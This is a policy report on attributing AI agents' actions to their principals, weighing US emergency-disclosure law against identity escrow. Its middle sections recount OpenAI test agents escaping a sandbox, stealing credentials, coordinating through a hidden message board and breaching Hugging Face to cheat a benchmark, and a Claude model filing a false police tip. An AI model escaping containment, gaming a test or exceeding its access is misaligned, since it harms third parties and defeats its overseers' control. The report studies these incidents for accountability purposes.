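# Emergency disclosure and key escrow as models for tracing AI agents quickly and accountably

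## What tracing an AI agent requires

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by acting in other systems, where it can send email, place orders, change files or move money. It runs in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes for the Australian government. The model plans a step, a surrounding program carries it out with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. The loop can run for hours without a person approving anything. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who is legally responsible for it.

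Someone harmed by an AI agent usually sees only the result, such as an emptied account or a wiped database. Attribution means establishing which agent took the action and who its principal is. This can take days, as it did in July 2026 after the AI-driven intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Communications law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Telephone companies and email providers hold records that police might use to locate a kidnapped child, and legislators have had to decide how police can get those records in time without gaining permanent access to everyone's.

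### From the action to the agent, and from the agent to the principal

Attribution needs one link from the action to the agent and another from the agent to the principal. The evidence for each link is different, and often different people hold it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on China's national identity system for agents, distinguishes these links and leaves it to a legal proceeding to join them. Employees of the system's operators co-wrote the paper.

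Linking an action to an agent depends on traces in the system that the agent used. The agent logs in with a credential, such as a password or a digital key. It may also sign its requests with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key sent them. The system can also keep a log. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give a sample entry in which "agent-42", acting for "user-123", creates a calendar event at 10:00 on 14 May 2026 under a permission that expires at 11:00. They want an independent party to keep such records, because an agent's own log proves little to an outsider, and they want the calendar service to record separately what it received. They acknowledge that their scheme fails if the service refuses to record anything or if all the operators collude.

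Matching an identifier such as "User-123" to a name requires an identity record, which is the stored information that links an agent to its principal, and a record holder, which is the company or agency that keeps all or part of this record. The record holder may be an AI company or a cloud host with a customer's billing details. An opening is the lookup or decryption of one agent's identity record. It yields subscriber data, which includes the account holder's name, address and contact details, but not what that person said or did with the account.

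Suppose an agent cancels four hundred insulin deliveries overnight at a medical wholesaler. The wholesaler's log contains the login of Mara, a purchasing clerk at one of the hospitals it supplies. Mara had given her password to an agent to save typing, so the wholesaler cannot tell from the log whether she, her agent or someone who stole the password cancelled the orders. Suppose instead that the agent logged in with a credential belonging to a company that runs ordering agents for thirty hospitals, but the company did not log which agent was working on which task. The wholesaler then knows whose software cancelled the orders, but not which hospital it was acting for. Even if the logs are perfect and the company opens the identity record, the record may name a man who rented out his passport for fifty dollars rather than the person who used it.

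*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes Mara's shortcut as a common one. The post also warns against long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that give one program access to another. A key does not prove identity, since anyone who finds it can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files. NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

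Logs of individual tasks matter more for agents than they did for older automation. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, on several services and for more than one principal. A record of who logged in therefore does little to show whom a particular action was for. "The agent" can also mean either a piece of software or one running instance of it, and Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, separates the identities of the two. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so a website can confirm that a request came from that product, but the signature doesn't show which customer it was for.

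The man with the passport is what He and colleagues call a straw principal, a definite legal person who is not the party actually responsible. Better signatures and logs don't help with this problem. A stricter identity check by the record holder at the start might help, but it would also require collecting more information about every honest customer.

### Why speed matters, and when a name helps

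Agents can act faster than people can follow. Tang and Saadé compare the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another temporarily wiped out roughly $1 trillion of market value before prices steadied within minutes. Some agents also exist only for the length of one subtask, so unless someone records what they do while they run, there may be no evidence left to examine.

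None of this shows that investigators need a name quickly. Tang and Saadé observe that defenders can often isolate a system, patch the hole or revoke an agent's access without establishing who was responsible. In the Chinese design that He and colleagues describe, services that require accountability check an agent's credential at every call, so a revoked credential stops working at the next call. The wholesaler could lock the agent out immediately and learn its principal's name days later.

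The principal's name is needed urgently when locking the agent out is not enough. The agent may be running on a machine that the victim cannot reach, and may be harming others too. Its principal may be able to start more agents under new credentials. In an accident, the principal may be willing and able to switch the agent off at once but unaware that anything is wrong. Compensation and prosecution also require a name (He and colleagues note that someone who watched an anonymous actor's every move would "still have no defendant"), but a week's delay seldom ruins a lawsuit. An emergency therefore justifies an opening only if the name will make possible something that revoking the agent's access will not.

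### Emergency access and escrow

Law and cryptography offer two models for reaching records that officials cannot normally see. One is emergency access to records that a company already keeps for its own reasons and that officials could ordinarily obtain only with a court order or similar authority. The law lifts that requirement when a trigger is met. A trigger is a condition that makes emergency access lawful, such as danger of death. In an emergency disclosure, the company voluntarily releases protected data to a government without a court order, and it may refuse. Under an emergency order, the company must provide access even though no independent body has yet approved it. Where the law provides for after-the-fact review, a judge or other independent body decides after access has begun whether it was justified.

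The other model is escrow. Someone deposits a sealed item with a third party before anything has gone wrong, and the third party may release it only under conditions fixed in advance. In key escrow, the item is a copy of a decryption key, deposited for later lawful use. In identity escrow, it is a person's identity. He and colleagues trace identity escrow to a 1998 paper by the cryptographers Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank, and they consider key escrow a related idea.

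Whoever obtains an escrowed key can read the messages it protects, including letters to a doctor or a lawyer, whereas opening an escrowed identity reveals only a name. Identity escrow also fits the way services deal with agents. Flanagan notes that a service can verify that an agent is authorized to take an action without knowing who authorized it, so the name can stay sealed while the agent works.

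For a single action, escrowing who people are is much less intrusive than escrowing what they say. But an agent's identifier appears on many actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifier that lets an auditor follow a task from service to service also makes it possible to correlate the user's activity across those services. Once an opening links a name to that identifier, it also links the name to everything else logged under it, which can be a great deal. Flanagan imagines a traveller who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

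How much an opening exposes depends partly on how finely the system records an agent's actions. He et al. describe a range of options, from no identity-bearing trace at all to one per connection, one per call to a service, or a signature on every message. Finer records make more actions attributable, but they also make one agent's actions easier to link to each other. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two ways to ease this trade-off. An agent can use a different identifier with each service, or it can encrypt a common identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. The first option leaves an investigator without a common identifier for following a task across services.

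Standing surveillance is the continuing ability to identify or follow people without a specific reason for each person. A ministry that can look up the principal behind any agent at any time has standing surveillance, even when it isn't looking anyone up. A store of sealed identity records need not be standing surveillance if the record holders can open them only one at a time and for a stated reason, and if that restriction is reliably enforced.

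### Five questions for any scheme

A telephone company's emergency desk and a cryptographic escrow have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What triggers access? "Danger of death" is narrow, and the cancelled insulin would meet it only if patients might run out. "Serious harm" would let in far more.
2. How fast is it? The clock runs from the request to a usable name, and for the victim it started earlier, with the search for the right record holder.
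3. Who decides? It may be a police officer, an employee of the record holder, a judge, or several parties who must all agree.
4. What does anyone check afterwards, and with what consequence? If a reviewer finds an opening unjustified and nothing follows, officials have little reason to take more care next time.
5. What must somebody collect about everyone in advance? An emergency exception can make do with whatever companies already keep. An identity system for all agents needs a record of each principal, nearly all of whom will never harm anybody.

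Good answers to some of these questions tend to worsen the answers to others. Each additional person who must approve an opening slows it down. A fast opening also requires an accurate record, which someone must have collected before the emergency from people who had done nothing to warrant it.

### Agent identification in late 2026

Components for identifying agents exist, at least inside companies. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password, and to SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities. Agents that consumers bring to a business are harder to identify. The business has little or no control over such an agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a human customer. Work on binding these agents to their users' identities is at an early stage.

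Official guidance is still mostly at the stage of asking questions. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper that NIST's cybersecurity centre published in February, asked what information an agent's identity must contain and whether it should be fixed or change with the task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference announcement. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out principles for building such systems. The centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's replacement for "AI"), was still soliciting comments and left open whether the project would lead to a practical demonstration.

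Even a successful demonstration would cover only the easier part of the problem. *Shaping the future of AI security*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, makes clear that the proposal concerns agents in enterprise settings. A company can register the agents it runs, but it can't register somebody else's agent that breaks into its systems.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has not got much further. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed a session on the subject in May, and the IETF declined the request on 6 July. An exploratory AUDIT session took place at a later meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan (2026) attended. The auditing architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz remains an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape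 of AI Standards* lists many other organisations working on AI standards, including ISO, IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and the ITU-T.

Calls for traceable identity have grown. Tang and Saadé want mechanisms that trace agents across time and systems and record who authorised them to do what. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs for agents and said that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies. China has built a national system that divides the identity record between two agencies. Reid and colleagues still count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend. They find no central authority that could impose a standard on the open internet, where agents from anywhere can meet.

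## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open internet connection, but they got out and went to Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

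Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still their principal because they ran on its computers and for its purposes. For about nine days, OpenAI did not know what they had done. Conditions for tracing the intrusion were fairly good, because Hugging Face was a technically strong company that recovered a detailed record of the attack, and OpenAI was a well-known American firm that cooperated once it knew. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably have taken longer to find.

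### The dates

OpenAI's technical report gives the date, and often the time, of each main event. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | The agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | They find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
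| 11 July, 04:38 | They obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | The two companies match their findings |
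| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face publicly described an attack by an autonomous agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but could not identify the system's operator or underlying model. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to date this contact to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

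The match came about nine days after the first secrets were stolen. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal count of roughly ten days, which fits the public announcement better than the match. More than eight of the nine days passed before the alert at OpenAI. Once somebody at OpenAI was searching, the match came fairly quickly, between 12 and 36 hours after the alert (OpenAI gives the date of the match but not the hour).

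The intrusion was over long before that. The last recovered action came less than 58 hours after the first secrets were stolen, and the agents needed under 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. Stopping them by finding their principal would have meant identifying it within two and a half days, but that took nine. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing who the principal was, by fixing the vulnerability, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials.

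The public waited five days to learn whose models were behind the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. During those five days, nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that it had.

### How the two companies made the match

The agents' attempts to take over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July. The alert had no obvious connection to Hugging Face, and OpenAI says these attempts were not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Investigators traced the agents' activity to an outsider's account on a file-storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found the account's credentials in a public archive of leaked text and used it to store files, some of which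 contained Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to get these credentials replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to the agents. A shared credential alone might have been a coincidence, since anyone can use a credential that has been exposed publicly, but the account and hostname as well left little doubt that OpenAI's agents were the intruder.

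Hugging Face therefore had a clue that included OpenAI's name. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or understood what it was. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on 17 July, when the two companies were discussing whether OpenAI's data was safe, the companies might have made the match three days sooner by comparing technical evidence.

Hugging Face had such evidence to compare because it had recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they used as a base, and had analysed the logs quickly. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it would have expected to take days.

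Luck also played a part. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face on 13 July, they would not have set off the alert six days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face might eventually have asked about the hostname, but it's hard to say when.

### What a disclosure request would have found

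If the police had acted on Hugging Face's complaint at once and asked every company on the trail for subscriber data, Hugging Face would have named the users whose credentials the agents had found in a public dataset. Organization 1 would have named the customer whose login had leaked. The agents' outside base was an application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and Modal would have named the customer who had left it open to anyone on the internet. These answers would have been accurate, but they would have led the police to people who had no part in the attack and did not know that the agents were using their credentials or application.

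Connection records would have been more useful than names. They show when somebody used an account and from which network address, so an investigator might have traced the borrowed accounts back towards OpenAI. But they also reveal more about the account's rightful owner than a name and address would, and each step back may require a new request to a different record holder.

The hostname was the best lead, and following it required no emergency powers, because OpenAI could have answered a question about its own server without releasing any customer's protected data. If OpenAI had received the question on 16 July and worked as fast as it did after the alert, it would have made the match by 18 July at the latest. That date is a rough guess, because the alert gave investigators much more recent evidence than a hostname would have.

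An answer on 18 July would have come too late for Hugging Face but in time for OpenAI. The agents were still running inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its clusters and reached stored secrets. OpenAI could have switched them off but did not know it needed to.

A formal emergency request would also have failed under an exception limited to danger of death, because the theft of datasets and passwords did not put anyone's life in danger. What the police did is unclear. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI's account of the match does not mention any police force.

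### What an escrowed identity would have changed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no credentials of their own that anyone could have linked to a sealed name. OpenAI never meant them to reach outside services, so it had no reason to give them an identity to use there. They logged in with people's credentials, and Hugging Face's systems treated them as those people.

Even if Hugging Face had required an escrowed identity from every agent, it would still have let these in, because they did not present themselves as agents. It would have had to require one from every human user as well, and so collect far more identities than a register of agents would hold. Even then, opening the escrowed identity would have revealed the name of whoever had lost the credential.

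A stricter design could tie each credential to a secret key, so that a leaked password alone would be useless. This would have made the agents' first steps harder, since they started with credentials that others had left exposed. But the protection might not have lasted long, because the agents went on to steal signing keys from both companies and forge new credentials with them.

Escrow would work better against an agent that stays within the system it has been given, such as a customer's purchasing agent that orders the wrong thing under its own credential. An agent that breaks into systems has already shown that it can obtain other people's credentials.

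Better records inside OpenAI would have helped more. Until early July, many of its research agents shared one credential for the package server, so a login there did not show which agent had acted. OpenAI removed that credential on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages on the server without logging in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents joined in the messaging and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. OpenAI needed to tell the 700 apart to know which test runs to stop, but Hugging Face did not, because they all had the same principal.

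### What OpenAI could have noticed earlier

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before anyone outside was harmed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over the package server with administrator rights. The people leading the 5 July response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Responders rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

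OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this same incident, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one. Even so, such an alert would have come about ten days before the actual match. A police request or the opening of a sealed identity could not have happened that early, because Hugging Face had not yet suffered any harm to report.

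For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's alert, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about one of the killings.

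Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, about nine times as long as the match between OpenAI and Hugging Face took. The 81 days include both the weeks before Anthropic noticed the tip and any time it spent investigating before it notified the police.

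The harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, although the police pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The Philadelphia case is in one way harder to attribute. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but a police officer who reads a worthless tip has little reason to suspect an AI model. Emergency disclosure starts with a request to an AI company, and here nobody would have made one. The police could require a verified identity with every tip, but that would scare off witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

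### Three ways attribution fails

Sometimes nobody holds a record that a court could order disclosed. On 16 July Hugging Face thought that its attacker might be using an open-weight model. If so, there might have been no AI company that could look up the customer. Hugging Face liked GLM-5.2 partly because it could use the model to analyse the logs without any data leaving its own machines, and an attacker who runs such a model gets the same privacy. A cloud host or internet provider may still have billing details, but tracing can fail there too. The application on Modal that the agents used as their base did not require a login, so its owner had no list of users to consult.

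In other cases the record holder does not know that it has the answer. OpenAI had logs of its agents' actions, but if the police had asked it on 17 July who had attacked Hugging Face, it could honestly have said that it did not know. In a later review, OpenAI found more cases, including a few accounts on other services that its models had entered during other tests. Anthropic similarly discovered three intrusions by its models after going through more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). A legal power to demand an answer is of little use in such cases unless the request includes something the company can search for, such as a hostname, an account or a time.

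A record holder may also refuse to disclose what it knows, though the events of 2026 offer less evidence of this. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the match, but it withheld some details from the public. It did not name Organization 1, and OpenAI (2026) said only that its models had used four accounts on four services and that it would notify the services' owners directly. Anthropic likewise disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website, but did not identify the website. METR's investigators worked under terms that let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. At the end of August, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) was still drawing attention to what OpenAI had not disclosed.

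Some of this silence may protect third parties whose accounts the agents misused. Both companies were also responsible for their own agents, so admitting it revealed only their own identities. A company whose paying customer runs the harmful agent would be revealing that customer's identity, perhaps based on a stranger's claim to be a victim or a police officer, and the law may forbid this except in an emergency.

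## Emergency disclosure under US law and its use by AI companies

Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code may stop an AI company from giving the police a customer's name. Congress enacted it in 1986 as part of the Stored Communications Act, to protect information people leave with telephone companies, email providers and computing services. The section bans disclosure, with several exceptions, including one for emergencies.

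### The ban and the emergency exception

The statute, as published by FindLaw, contains three bans. A company that offers the public an electronic communication service, such as email, may not knowingly divulge the contents of messages it stores. A company that offers the public a remote computing service, meaning storage or processing on the company's own machines, may not divulge the contents of what customers store or process there. These two bans apply whoever is asking. The third covers records about a customer, such as a name or billing address, and applies only when the recipient is a "governmental entity".

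The emergency exception is worded almost identically at (b)(8), which covers contents, and (c)(4), which covers records. If a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay, it may give a government body the communications or information that relate to the emergency.

The provider itself must believe there is an emergency. A detective may be certain that a child's life is at risk, but the exception does not apply if the employee who reads the request doesn't believe it. If the employee honestly believes a false story, the disclosure is still lawful, even when the detective exaggerated or an impostor forged the request.

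Under both clauses a company "may" divulge information, so a company that refuses breaks no law, and the police must then get a subpoena, court order or warrant. Section 2702 does not require a judge to review an emergency disclosure, before or after it happens. It also does not require anyone to tell the user, who may therefore have no chance to object.

The emergency disclosure exception can be very fast because one employee can decide alone. It also does not require the company to collect anything in advance, but if the company never checked its customer's name, the police get an unverified name.

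### How Congress loosened the test

Congress added the emergency exceptions in October 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The original wording was stricter, and the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) includes it in the notes on each amendment.

| Year | Test for releasing contents | Test for releasing records |
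|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Provider "reasonably believes" that "immediate danger" requires disclosure without delay | Provider "reasonably believes" that "immediate danger" justifies disclosure |
| 2002 | Provider believes "in good faith" that "danger" requires disclosure without delay | No change |
| 2006 | No change | Same test as for contents |

Under the 2001 wording, a court could ask whether a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have believed in the emergency. The later good-faith standard is easier to meet, because it depends mainly on whether the provider was honest. Removing the word "immediate" had a limited effect, because the emergency must still require disclosure without delay. A threat to kill someone next month, for example, meets the test only if waiting for a warrant would be too risky.

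The 2002 amendment also let providers release contents in an emergency to any federal, state or local government body, rather than only to a law enforcement agency as before.

Congress did not change the test for disclosing records in 2002. For more than three years, a provider therefore needed stronger grounds to give the police a customer's name than to give them the customer's messages, although messages usually reveal far more.

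### The reports to Congress

The section's only regular check is an annual report, which Congress added in 2006. The Attorney General must tell the judiciary committees of both houses how many accounts the Justice Department received contents from under the emergency exception, and summarise the basis for disclosure in cases where the department closed the investigation without charges.

The early reports were short letters. Hartling (2007), an acting assistant attorney general, reported 17 accounts for the second half of 2006. Seven investigations had ended without charges, four into bomb threats and three into death threats. The Justice Department had also requested six disclosures on behalf of foreign governments and did not know whether they had led to charges abroad.

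A year later, Benczkowski (2008) reported nine accounts for all of 2007 and two closed investigations, both into death threats. He also corrected the number of disclosures the department had received in late 2006 from thirteen to eleven. The previous letter had not given a total of thirteen, but its seven closed cases and six foreign requests add up to that number.

The count reported to Congress covered only a small part of the practice. It included only disclosures of contents to the Justice Department, leaving out disclosures of records and any disclosure to city police. Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* dates the duty to count disclosures of records to 2015, so for nine years nobody had to tell Congress how often the department obtained a name this way. The count also left out the telephone records that the FBI collected with its "exigent letters"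 in the 2000s. Even now, the department has to explain a disclosure only if it included contents and the investigation closed without charges. While an investigation stays open, even for years, Congress receives only the count.

### Which AI incidents qualify

An AI agent that tampers with hospital ventilators clearly creates a danger of death, but one that empties a bank account or copies a company's customer database does not, however large the loss. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore fell outside the emergency disclosure exception. Congress took a broader view in another statute, which allows emergency tracing orders for some attacks on computers.

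The four hundred cancelled insulin deliveries are a harder case because the AI company's employee would need some idea of how much insulin the patients had left. The exception would probably apply if the patients had enough for two days. With three weeks' supply, the danger would still be real, but the police might have time to get a subpoena, and the emergency would not require disclosure without delay.

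When the exception does not apply, investigators can still have the evidence preserved. Under its published policy on government requests, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days at an agency's valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again (OpenAI, 2026). The company warns that it may not otherwise keep the records. The police can then obtain the user's name with a subpoena, which may be good enough for a theft.

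The statute has two other exceptions that do not depend on danger to life. One lets a provider disclose contents or records where this is "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights or property. An AI company could use this exception to report a customer to the police if the customer's agent broke into the company's own systems. It would be much harder to use if the agent robbed somebody else. The company might argue that the customer had infringed its rights by breaking its terms of service, but then almost any misconduct by a customer would qualify, and the word "necessarily" would mean very little.

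The other route, (c)(6), is wider because it lets a provider give records about a customer to "any person other than a governmental entity". It has no emergency test and requires no report to Congress, so a private party can sometimes get a name more easily than the police can. The medical wholesaler could telephone the AI company and ask whose agent had cancelled the insulin, and section 2702 would not forbid the company to answer. The wholesaler could then pass the name to the police, because the ban on giving records to the government applies only to providers.

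Contracts and other privacy laws may still prevent the company from answering, and it has good reason to be careful with a caller who may be lying about being a victim. The wholesaler can get only records this way, because the ban on disclosing contents also applies to private recipients. If the police had sent the wholesaler to ask on their behalf, a court might treat the request as coming from the police.

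### Is an AI company covered?

Congress wrote section 2702 decades before chatbots, and it is uncertain how the law applies to them. A person typing to a chatbot exchanges text with a machine on the company's servers, which looks more like computer processing than email. That would make the AI company a remote computing service.

For such services, however, the ban on divulging contents covers material only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and is not authorised to access it to provide other services. A company that is permitted to train its next model on customers' chats arguably has wider access than this, so those chats might fall outside the ban. The ban on giving records to the government has no such condition. An AI company could therefore be allowed to give the police a customer's conversations but not the customer's name.

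All three bans also apply only to providers that offer their services to the public. A hospital that runs a purchasing agent for its own staff is not such a provider, and neither was OpenAI when it ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Section 2702 therefore does not restrict what such organisations can tell the police about their own agents.

The large AI companies behave as though the Stored Communications Act covers them. OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's report on government requests both refer to the part of the Act under which agencies ask providers to preserve data. A court could still decide that the Act does not cover these companies.

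The dispute over whether the law covers AI companies makes little difference in a real emergency, because a covered company may disclose under the exception and an uncovered one doesn't need it. It matters more after an ordinary theft, when an uncovered company could volunteer its customer's name to the police without a subpoena, unless its own promises to customers prevented it.

### What the companies require

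OpenAI promises to apply a stricter standard than the statute does. It says it will respond to a government request only if it receives valid legal process or believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. Section 2702 requires only that the information relate to the emergency.

The difference could decide a case about an agent. Suppose a customer's agent is interfering with a hospital's equipment and OpenAI can stop it by suspending the account. After that, the customer's name may no longer be necessary to prevent harm, and the police would need a subpoena to get it. If the customer could restart the agent on another company's model, the name might still be necessary.

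An officer who makes an emergency request to OpenAI must give a name and contact details, describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for legal process. The request must also specify the records and the period they cover, and explain how the data would help. OpenAI takes requests through an online portal. For ordinary legal process, it requires enough information to identify the account unambiguously, which a victim of an agent may not have. It doesn't list this requirement for emergencies, so an officer who has only a time and a description of what the agent did could still submit a request, though it might not succeed.

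The policy also fills part of the gap on notice. OpenAI notifies users of a government demand before complying unless the law forbids it, but may withhold notice in an emergency where notice could be dangerous. It promises to notify users once a legal prohibition ends, but it is unclear whether this promise covers users it chose not to notify because of an emergency. Anthropic also notifies users and makes a similar exception for emergencies.

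Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes the same kind of voluntary disclosure but refers to an "imminent risk" of serious injury or death. Congress dropped the word "immediate" from the statute years ago, but Meta's policy still uses a similar term.

### How often the police ask

OpenAI received no emergency requests in the first half of 2024. Its report for the second half lists one, and the company disclosed data in response. The numbers have risen quickly since, according to its report for late 2025 and the 2026 figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

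| Company and period | Emergency requests | Requests for records | Requests for contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 1 | 57 | 13 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 | 224 | 75 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | 620 | 146 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Emergency requests to OpenAI and ordinary requests for records both nearly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, when emergency requests made up only about 3.5 per cent of the total. The police seem to be making more requests of both kinds to AI companies, and there is no sign in these numbers that they are using emergency requests to avoid subpoenas.

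OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, compared with 65 per cent of requests for records and 83 per cent of requests for contents. The report doesn't give reasons. OpenAI may have been sceptical about the emergencies, but it may also have had no matching account, or officers may have come back with a warrant. Ten requests are too few to establish a pattern.

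Neither company's report separates requests about AI agents from requests about people who typed something alarming into a chatbot. Neither says how long the company took to answer each request. The public therefore cannot tell from the reports whether emergency disclosure has ever identified the principal of an AI agent, or how quickly it would do so.

### Tumbler Ridge

An emergency request comes from an officer who already suspects something. Section 2702 also lets a company go to the police first, which is usually called a referral. The best-known case of a referral that did not happen involves the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The case concerned a person using a chatbot, not an agent acting on its own, but the company faced the same decision about whether to name a customer.

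On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there before killing herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). Eleven days later, CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months before the shooting. OpenAI's staff had considered telling the police but decided against it.

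OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers examined it and banned the user, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some employees disagreed and urged the company to alert the Canadian police.

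OpenAI's threshold was stricter than the legal standard for disclosures to American authorities, which Congress changed in 2002 so that the danger no longer had to be immediate. Even under that looser standard, reviewers who saw no credible plan could hardly have claimed a good-faith belief that an emergency required disclosure without delay.

The killer soon got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the police released her name and then reported to them. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then already contacted the RCMP, Canada's federal police, about the case.

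### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

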